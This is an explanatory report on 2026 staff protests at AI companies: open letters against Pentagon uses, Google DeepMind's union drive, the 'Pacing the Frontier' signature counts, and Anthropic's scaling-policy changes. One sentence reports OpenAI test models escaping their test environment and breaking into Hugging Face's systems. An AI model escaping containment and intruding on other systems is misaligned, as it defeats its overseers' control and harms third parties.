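While Anthropic was resisting, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". The letter urged the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight".

The number of signatures grew quickly. The Decoder reported an early count of 175 from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatories, about half of whom gave their names. *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) reported 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI as of 28 February, all confirmed as current employees. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging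 limits* later reported a total of nearly a thousand.

These are small shares of the staff at two large companies. The 93 people from OpenAI would have been about 12% of its staff in November 2023, when 97% signed the letter supporting Sam Altman, and the company has grown considerably since.

More than 100 Google AI employees wrote separately to Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, asking for the same two limits. Dean had already expressed support for Anthropic's position, so this was not simply a dispute between staff and executives.

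The authors of "We Will Not Be Divided" had a theory about why the Pentagon might succeed. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026), they wrote that it was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". An invented example shows when they would be right. Suppose that the Pentagon will give way if two companies both refuse. Compared with accepting, a joint refusal is worth $300 million to each company's leader, counting the value they place on the limits, while refusing alone costs $500 million. If q is the probability that the other company refuses, refusing is worthwhile when

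q × 300 > (1 − q) × 500

which means that q must be above 62.5%. A letter that raised a leader's estimate of q from 50% to 70% would change the decision. But it would have no effect on a leader who wanted the contract regardless of what the other company did, or who saw a rival's refusal as an opportunity.

OpenAI's behaviour does not fit the theory well. Anthropic had refused publicly, so Altman knew where it stood. He had also said that week that OpenAI would not allow its models in autonomous weapon systems. Yet he was already negotiating with the Pentagon, and announced a deal hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, according to Hvylya. He may still have doubted that Google or Elon Musk's company xAI would hold out. He may also have thought that his deal protected the same limits in another form. He could learn employees' opinions from the letter, but he needed to predict the decisions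 of other chief executives.

The protest may have had more influence on the terms. Altman later apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Customers were also boycotting ChatGPT by then, so it is impossible to tell how much the staff protest contributed.

Objections extended beyond safety staff. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the dispute. Fortune (2026) reported in March that employees of Google and OpenAI had also filed a brief, in a personal capacity, supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. Executives were less united. Amodei had accused Altman of "dictator-style praise to Trump", and he apologised for an internal post that leaked during the dispute.

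### Google's agreement

In late April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. When news of the likely deal leaked, about 600 employees signed a letter to Pichai opposing it. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan in May that the number had grown to around a thousand. Google replied in a memo to staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

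The agreement states that Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said Google would also have to remove technical safeguards that stopped the government from doing something lawful. OpenAI's contract appeared to give a firmer guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance, though the company has published only a small part of it.

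Limiting the Pentagon to lawful uses of AI may still allow mass surveillance. US authorities can legally buy commercial data about people from brokers and, without any illegal search, use AI to combine scattered records of a person's movements, purchases and contacts.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and publicly called its terms "shameful". The researcher who spoke to Nolan worried mainly that the contract would set a precedent for more capable systems. He was less worried about immediate use in weapons, because current language models are too large and slow to run on a drone. He also said that many colleagues did not know about the deal because Google had never clearly told them.

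### The case for military work

Leaders at both Google and Anthropic argue that democracies need the best AI for their defence. In the statement PC Gamer quoted, Amodei wrote of the "existential importance of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies". If authoritarian governments will equip their armies with AI whatever Western companies do, a company that withholds its models weakens its own side without making war less automated. Staff who oppose all military work need an answer to this argument. They could reply that Western restraint might make international limits easier to agree, or that their own governments also misuse weapons, but neither reply removes the danger from hostile states.

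A second argument is that elected governments should decide how to fight wars, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Anthropic partly agrees. After being designated a supply chain risk, it said that operational decisions belong to the military and that its two exceptions concerned only broad categories of use. The Pentagon takes the argument further by demanding permission for all lawful uses, which would leave every limit to the law. This is less persuasive while the law on AI surveillance and weapons remains so incomplete.

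Google also emphasises that it is one of many suppliers. In April, Google spokeswoman Jenn Crider said the company was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" supporting national security. She added that Google remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight.

That is very close to what the signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" wanted. On these two uses, the dispute at Google is less about which limits are right than about who should enforce them. Many staff want limits that bind the customer, while the leadership has accepted a statement of intent. Google's leaders may trust the Pentagon to respect that statement, in which case they would see little difference between the two. Or they may have signed without that trust because they care more about the benefits of the contract than about the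 limits. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is correct.

### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

In May 2026, some of Google DeepMind's UK staff sought more leverage by asking management to recognise the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reported that they hoped to form the first union at a frontier AI laboratory. They want Google to stop supplying AI to the Israeli and US militaries and to restore its weapons pledge. These demands go well beyond the two limits in the February letter.

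According to the CWU, 98% of its members at Google DeepMind voted for the request. Only people who had already chosen to join the union took part (Fortune, 2026), so the vote is poor evidence of what the whole workforce wants. Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through ACAS, a public body that helps settle workplace disputes (Morningstar, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*).

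John Chadfield of the CWU said that management had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as a "box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and had listened to employees both for and against a union. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that can order a ballot if it finds enough support. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reported that the union would cover about 1,000 staff. By 1 December the organisers expected a vote soon, but there was still no public date.

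Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, puts the number of staff at 1,200 and says the union will win if more people vote for it than against it. The organisers hope for a turnout above 50%. If 601 people voted and 301 voted yes, the union would win with the votes of about a quarter of the staff.

Even a large victory in the ballot might not give staff a say over military contracts. Management argues that employees may bargain only about matters such as hours and holiday pay. This argument is strong because the UK's compulsory recognition procedure normally covers only pay, hours and holidays. The organisers want a right to refuse, on ethical grounds, projects such as technology that lets armies automate killing. Google could agree to this, but the ballot alone probably wouldn't oblige it to.

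The union has leverage because its members are hard to replace. Employees told Steinhorn that Google DeepMind worries so much about losing researchers that it has not laid anyone off in years. Sofia Liguori, a former research engineer who supported the union, said that models such as Gemini need constant maintenance and that the companies could not withstand a strike. She added that a strike was not close.

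Liguori resigned on 20 October 2026. She had worked since 2023 on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently, and began protesting over Project Nimbus when she returned from maternity leave in August 2025. She told Breese that a senior manager refused her request to discuss it at a team meeting, and that someone deleted articles she had posted internally if they contained the word "genocide". She stopped working when Google announced its Pentagon contract in April, and used sick leave and holiday until she left. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her resignation letter, in which she wrote that she no longer believed the technology would "have a net positive impact on society".

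Liguori risked a lawsuit by speaking publicly, because Google DeepMind's contracts contained a lifelong non-disparagement clause. In early November an executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce it against former employees who criticised Google. Liguori's campaign probably contributed to this, although *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that current staff were objecting too. The company, like OpenAI in 2024, gave way quickly on a gag clause, but this was a small concession, and it has kept both military contracts.

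### Why protest worked better in 2018

The size of the contracts explains little. Google executives told staff in 2018 that Maven was worth only about $9 million, which made it easy to give up, but even a $200 million contract like Anthropic's would be tiny compared with Google's revenue. In both years, Google stood to gain more from future business. In 2018 it was thought to be pursuing a Pentagon cloud contract worth billions of dollars, according to CRN's *Reports*. It withdrew from the bidding that October, saying that it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles and that it lacked some of the required government certifications. If the first reason was sincere, the pledge led Google to give up a chance at far more money than Maven was worth.

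Government pressure was much stronger in 2026. Google had seen the Pentagon try to cut Anthropic off from the whole defence industry, and could tell its staff that refusal carried serious legal and business risks. That pressure may well explain why the April letter failed, but it cannot explain why Google dropped its weapons pledge more than a year earlier, before the dispute began. A wish to please the new administration may have played a part in that earlier decision.

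Layoffs have probably weakened staff influence too. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that cost-cutting had made it harder for employees to organise, and that companies now thought AI might replace engineers. In July 2026, 4,500 workers signed a petition asking Google's leaders for protection against layoffs, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). That is over four times the number who opposed the Pentagon deal. The petition shows that job security is a common worry, but also that thousands of people will still sign a demand addressed to Pichai. Staff at Google DeepMind, where employees say there have been no recent layoffs, have not changed the leadership's mind either.

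Rivals were already willing to take such work in 2018, when Amazon and Microsoft sold cloud services to governments. But when Google signed in 2026, OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms for classified AI work, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had also done so by early May. Google's leaders could plausibly believe that refusing would change very little about how the military used AI. The presence of rivals makes refusal harder to justify to anyone who judges it only by its effect on the battlefield, but it does not settle the decision, since Anthropic refused despite having every reason to expect that rivals would replace it.

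Staff opinion may also have shifted. Nearly 5% of the roughly 85,000 people employed by Google's parent company in early 2018 signed that year's main protest letter, compared with about 0.5% of its roughly 190,000 employees in 2026. Protesters' demands also became more moderate, at least outside the union. In 2018 employees wanted Google out of the business of war, while "We Will Not Be Divided" allowed for most military work. One Google DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people in the United States seemed more concerned about AI's existential risk than about contracts with war departments.

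But fewer signatures do not necessarily mean less opposition. Laura Nolan said that after Maven, Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which had made organising easier. Without them, some employees may not have heard about the 2026 letter. A secret union ballot at Google DeepMind would reach everyone eligible to vote, including people afraid to put their names to a letter. But some may vote yes for better pay or no because they dislike unions, whatever they think of the Pentagon.

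## The Pacing the Frontier statement, July 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies appealed to the US government in a statement that several of their leaders also signed. In most earlier disputes, staff had tried to change the minds of their own leaders or directors.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned of "a real risk" that automating AI research would speed up progress beyond human understanding or control. Its signers wrote that society might need to buy time, but that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

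The staff who signed did not ask anyone to slow down now. They also did not specify what the tools should be, who should decide to use them, or how dangerous things would have to get before anyone used them. One such tool might let inspectors check how much computing power a company uses for automated research. No company had promised to slow down, so staff were not defending an existing safety commitment.

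A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face. The news probably persuaded some people to sign, but Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause in early June, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

### Counting the signatures

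A copy of the public list saved on 28 July (akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) contains 1,134 signatures, 867 of them named. The total reached 1,224 within about a day and 1,386 by 19 September, according to a later version of *Pacing the Frontier*.

The best available headcounts come from Andrew Trask, who looked up how many people gave each company as their employer on LinkedIn. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces his figures. Combined with the list of 28 July, they give these shares:

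| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed | Anonymous signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 | 9.6% | about 127 (24%) |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 | 3.2% | about 58 (18%) |
| Google | 191 | 10,219 (Google DeepMind) | 1.9% | about 67 (35%) |
| Meta | 62 | not counted | unknown | about 11 (18%) |

The other 18 signers worked elsewhere, mostly at smaller companies such as Thinking Machines. None of the named signers came from xAI.

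Google's share is the least certain. Some Google signers worked outside Google DeepMind, for instance in the cloud business, so the share of DeepMind's staff who signed is lower than 1.9%. Google signers made up about 0.1% of all employees at Google's parent company.

Even at Anthropic, nine in ten employees had not signed, but a missing signature is weak evidence of an employee's opinion. Many people may not have seen the statement before it made the news. Others may have agreed with it but not wanted the attention, or thought that one more name would change nothing. Some may have refused on principle because they found the statement too strong, and others because they found it too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, complained that the text was "softpedaling", and an employee who shared his view might have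 refused to sign. The list alone is consistent with support at Anthropic anywhere between about 10% and nearly 100%.

By September, only 252 more people had signed the statement in over seven weeks. Few people at these companies can have been unaware of it by then, so lack of awareness is a poor explanation for most of the missing signatures. Those who didn't sign may have been indifferent, disagreed with the statement, or felt it had already achieved its purpose.

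By 28 February, 573 Google employees had signed "We Will Not Be Divided", the letter against the Pentagon's demands. That is three times as many as signed this statement on its first day, so the low turnout at Google was not due to a general reluctance to sign letters. At OpenAI, more employees signed the July statement (330) than the February letter (93). Google's staff may care more about surveillance and weapons than about runaway AI research, though the organisers of the two letters may also have reached different people.

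Google's signers were also the most likely to sign anonymously, perhaps because their leadership had recently gone ahead with a Pentagon contract over staff protests. Fear of management doesn't explain the whole pattern, though. About a quarter of Anthropic's signers were anonymous too, and they are unlikely to have feared punishment for agreeing with their chief executive. They may have wanted to avoid journalists or online abuse. The anonymous share at Meta was no higher than at OpenAI, even though Meta's chief executive publicly took the other side. But Meta's 11 signers are too few to prove much, and its most nervous employees may not have signed.

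Still, signing had become much easier at OpenAI. In June 2024, the four current employees who signed the "right to warn" letter all did so anonymously. In July 2026, about 270 signed the Pacing the Frontier statement by name. The 2026 request was milder, and the company supported it.

The signers included recruiters, salespeople and engineers who train new models, as well as safety staff. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the team that trains Claude's base models, wrote that AI systems did more of the work every month and that a rapid acceleration "might be dangerous for society". Such a warning is harder for leaders to dismiss when it comes from the people who produce their next model.

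### Which leaders signed

Dario Amodei and several of Anthropic's other co-founders signed the statement. So did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, as well as Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs his own AI company, added their names later.

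The named signers of 28 July did not include Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Sundar Pichai, Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk. Amodei was the exception among the heads of the largest companies, and most of the other senior signers ran research. The difference could come from their jobs. A chief scientist sees how much research AI already does, while a chief executive also has to reassure investors and deal with governments.

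OpenAI officially endorsed the statement, so Altman's missing signature did not mean he opposed it. The company said it hoped to help the government develop the tools. It expected the world to need them "at some point in the future", which is less urgent than many of its employees' comments. Anthropic also endorsed the statement, but neither Google nor Meta appears to have done so.

The day after publication, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the text. Axios' report on the prisoner's dilemma credits the company, while Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) credits its researchers. Researchers acting on their own initiative would have been helping to write a staff petition. But if OpenAI's leaders were involved, the text may have omitted whatever they would not accept, which would partly explain why staff and leaders agreed on it. Altman also said that he had discussed the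 need for pacing with the White House.

Zuckerberg took a different view. On the day his chief scientist signed, he said that rival laboratories' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. He also thought that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values". Two weeks later, he published a 6,500-word essay in which he said the biggest risk was the concentration of power over AI in one government or company (Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026)).

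Zuckerberg and Zhao may disagree mainly about whether runaway AI or concentrated power is the more likely danger, which is a difference of belief. Someone can fear both, and Zhao's published comment calls only for "responsibility and thoughtfulness". Luke Drago of Thinking Machines signed even though he thought many proposals for a slowdown would put AI in too few hands. He wanted to develop a better mechanism before a crisis produced a bad one. Zuckerberg's position also gives him a reason to be sceptical, because Meta supports open models, which anyone can download and which would be hard to recall under a slowdown.

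### Held back by competition

The statement supports a comforting account of the gap between staff and leadership, in which both groups want to be careful and competition stops them. Axios compared the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma. In the invented example below, each number is the value of an outcome to one company's leader:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
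| Company races | 4 | 1 |

Racing is better for the company whatever the rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival doesn't race, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival does. If the rival has the same preferences, both race and get 1, although both would rather have 3. Learning that the rival is also worried doesn't change either company's best choice, so only an enforceable agreement will help.

But suppose the leader fears that even the winner of a race could lose control of its AI, and so values racing ahead alone at 2 instead of 4. The leader now prefers to slow down if the rival does too, and mainly needs assurance that the rival will. A public statement could then be useful in itself. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. He also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms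 before the government got involved.

Many signers' comments fit this account. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic said the pace pressured companies to "cut corners on safety", but neither he nor Scholz accused their leaders of wanting the wrong things.

However, signers who agreed that brakes might be necessary disagreed about when to use them. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Hadfield did not yet consider the current pace dangerous. Danny Sawyer of Google DeepMind feared that poorly planned pacing could do more harm than good. Only 70 people, or 6% of signers, had commented by the end of the first day, and they were probably among the most engaged, so the comments show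 the range of opinion but not how common each view was. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

A leader and an employee could therefore both sign the statement and still disagree about the next release. Their signatures are good evidence that they share a fear, but don't show that they would make the same sacrifice to prevent what they fear.

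### What a signature cost

The less flattering explanation is that leaders lose nothing by asking the government to act. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote in a comment quoted by The Next Web, "It is their company. They could just stop." His objection applies most strongly to Amodei, who, unlike most of the other signers, has the authority to slow his company down.

Amodei could reasonably reply to the demand to stop altogether that less careful rivals would take the lead if Anthropic stopped alone. But a company can move some researchers from capabilities to safety, or test for longer, while still competing, so the lack of an international agreement is no excuse for neglecting safety work. Thezvi, who strongly supports the statement, thinks the companies are "massively underinvesting" in that work and that doing more would be in their own interest.

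Signing also has a low expected cost when government action is unlikely. Suppose a slowdown would cost a company $10 billion, but its chief executive thinks that signing raises the chance of a slowdown by only 1 percentage point. The expected cost of signing is then $100 million, and the executive may think the goodwill of worried staff is worth that much.

According to Nolan, the Trump administration had spent the previous two months restricting new models with few clear rules. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. Executives who had just been through this took some risk by asking the same government to develop stronger controls.

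Lobbying is a better test of a company's sincerity than signing a statement. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that governments had not yet required. Without reliable outside checks, no company could be sure that its rivals had slowed down, so opposing mandatory audits is hard to reconcile with supporting pacing, although a company might still object to the details of a particular bill.

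### Who would gain from a slowdown

Some critics suspect the leading companies want regulation because it would keep competitors out. A large company can more easily afford audits and lawyers than a new one. A slowdown could also preserve the current ranking, so a limit that applied equally to everyone might still benefit the leader. Amodei has called for tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help Chinese companies develop powerful open models, some of which compete with his company's.

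One reply is that rules for the most advanced systems would apply first to the companies whose employees signed. Tim Fist, whose suggestions thezvi discusses, would focus the rules on frontier development and serious, irreversible harm, which would spare most small companies. OpenAI's resistance to state audits would also be hard to explain if the leading companies expected regulation to protect them, unless OpenAI only wanted rules it had helped write.

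The suspicion is also less plausible for the staff than for their employers. When he signed, Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI said he was "firmly opposed to regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Employees with shares could profit if regulation protected their company's lead, but they could also lose a lot if a slowdown disappointed investors. In any case, a rule can benefit a company and still be right, so the motive doesn't settle whether the tools are necessary.

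China is a more serious difficulty. The economist Christian Catalini doubted that Chinese companies would hold back just because American ones did, according to The Next Web. The signers had partly anticipated this by requesting an international effort. Others argue that the United States could risk slowing down first. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that a US slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, because the American models they could copy or steal would be less advanced.

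### What governments have done

The US government did not adopt the request. On 8 September the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A few days later President Trump rejected the slowdown that Amodei, Altman and Musk had called for two days earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He considered the warnings exaggerated, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). China's foreign ministry accused the American companies of "fearmongering".

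Later that month the two governments took a small step in the direction the signers wanted. They set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. Such a channel could help contain an accident, but it isn't a way to verify how fast either country is developing AI.

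On 29 September, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of oversight: controls on the models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of the board. None of them limits the speed of development. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding. Amodei, Pichai, Musk and Zuckerberg signed despite disagreements among the leaders about pacing, as did Greg Brockman for OpenAI.

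By mid-November there was still no agreement on what pacing would involve. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) wrote, "No one knows what that means," but still expected governments to attempt it.

### What companies have done

In September, shortly after the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, Amodei went further than the statement he had signed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities now. He wanted democratic countries to coordinate first and then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, whatever its rivals did. According to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, Altman promised to do the same, and Hassabis and Musk supported the plan. Anthropic and OpenAI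 have since brought in such evaluators, and OpenAI paused some of its training that autumn.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, makes the more specific proposal that companies be required to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version and is delaying one pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training a model) by six weeks. Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

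Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown, has estimated how much delay these measures would cause. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate that a permanent 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research would continue, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. The estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that Anthropic's leadership is willing to give up a little speed without waiting for a government, though far less than many of Amodei's fellow signatories think is necessary.

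## Anthropic, 2021 to 2026: shared fears and disagreement about racing

Anthropic began with a disagreement among the people running OpenAI. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. According to Landymore in *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge That Was Supposedly the Whole Point*, they felt that OpenAI had gone astray. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Dario Amodei denied that they had left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because they objected to selling AI products. He said they had disagreed about how to do it, and that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision when you could carry out your own.

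Anthropic's founders chose what Hirschman called exit (leaving an organization) over voice (trying to change it from within). Starting a competitor gave them a new way to influence OpenAI, but it also added another company to the race. Some Anthropic staff now question whether that influence justifies the added competition.

### The case for careful developers at the front

The argument for Anthropic's existence starts from the claim that someone will build very powerful AI whatever any one company does. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that holding back would deprive people of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian states. One objection is that this belief is partly self-fulfilling, because each company that acts on it gives the others a reason to hurry. The claim was also more convincing in 2021, when Anthropic was a small start-up whose absence would have changed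 little. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic is now winning the race, so its rivals would have less to chase if it slowed down.

Amodei also believes that the danger depends heavily on how developers build AI. In his November essay, he rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, like a roll of the dice. He thinks careful training, testing and safeguards can make the risks very small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but he complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts the same of future systems without arguing for it. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, even the most careful company may fail.

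A careful company would protect few people if its rivals stayed careless, so Anthropic needs to influence them. Amodei calls his method a "Race to the Top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's safety policy within months of its publication, which gives his account some independent support. But Amodei concedes that a leading company also speeds up the whole field, and that the method works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws others into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence.

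The bargain lowers the risk of a catastrophe only if Anthropic reduces that risk more by making other developers careful than it raises it by speeding them up. Nobody has measured either effect, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the risk would be 20% without Anthropic. If the added care takes off 6 percentage points and the extra speed adds 4, the risk falls to 18%. If the extra speed adds 8 points instead, the risk rises to 22%, and the founders have made things worse despite their good practices.

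Finally, the company has to stay careful even when that costs money. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest can't be aligned, and notes that he was not worried enough to delay the stock market listing. Other companies can also tell themselves that they are the careful ones. If three competitors each race because they distrust the other two, at least two of them are wrong to think they are the most responsible.

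### The promise to pause

Anthropic's main evidence of its restraint was the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first published in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to wait until it had stricter protections against misuse and theft in place.

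The policy grouped these protections into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic described the second and third levels in detail but left the fourth and above largely undefined, hoping to work them out when it knew more.

Anthropic revised the policy several times before 2026, for reasons given in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to prioritize frequent tests over good ones. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before its models reached the level below. In May 2025, the same month it activated the third level, it decided that security at that level did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Several of the changes made the policy easier to follow, though Anthropic also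 added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, went much further. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the second list alone. It publishes safety goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as binding, along with regular risk reports. The promise to delay survives only in certain situations:

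| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | To delay until it at least matches them |
| One competitor adopts a better measure that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

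The table leaves out a close race against careless rivals, when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. In April 2026 the company clarified that it might consider pausing in other situations too, but it did not promise to do so.

### Why Anthropic gave it up

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests had given ambiguous results. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but even an extensive laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the highest levels of security might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which considered protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

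Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Attack of the Fanboy.

Holden Karnofsky, a safety specialist rather than a commercial executive, led the rewrite. He had helped devise policies of this kind in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says that he had pushed for the change for about a year and was excited about it rather than resigned to it. He is not a typical employee, because he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, but his argument draws on experience of the work. He thinks rigid rules can force safety staff to spend their time on compliance instead of the most important risks, and can tempt colleagues to satisfy the letter of a rule that they find unreasonable.

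Karnofsky also describes confusion about what the old policy required. Some people thought third-level security should stop even Anthropic's own skilled engineers from stealing a model, while others thought the target was lower. He credits the policy with a partial success in getting many busy teams to cooperate on filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. He doubts the company would have achieved this without a very similar policy, but is unsure whether it was worth all the effort.

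By Karnofsky's account, most people had understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers once AI could dramatically accelerate AI research. He saw no way to achieve that within two years except by pausing, potentially for years, or by restricting models so tightly that the effect would be similar. By November 2026, Anthropic had said that its models met its current version of that threshold, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The old and new thresholds are not identical, but under the old rules the company would probably have had to choose that autumn between a long pause and an embarrassing last-minute revision.

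Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never a main goal of these policies and that Anthropic always reserved the right to change its own. But he accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had made a binding commitment. Some outsiders recall employees assuring them that it had. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with admitting the change in advance but argues that it broke promises people had relied on. Mowshowitz's argument is stronger here, because people who took a job at a company because of a commitment lose something when it is withdrawn, even though the company may have good reasons for withdrawing it.

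Anthropic's staff do not appear to have protested publicly. They may have agreed with Karnofsky, argued internally or decided that they could no longer change the outcome. Mrinank Sharma, who led the company's safeguards research team, resigned on 9 February, two weeks before the new version came out. His public letter is poor evidence of a dispute over the policy, despite the timing and his role as lead author of research on the filters that Karnofsky counts as the old policy's partial success. Sharma warned of a world in peril from several connected crises, of which AI was only one, and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself as well as in the organisation. He planned to study poetry and didn't identify a decision that he opposed.

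### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon was far more direct. He had spent three years on pretraining research, working to make models more capable, first at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic. He announced his resignation in September 2026 in posts viewed more than 150 million times, writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly."

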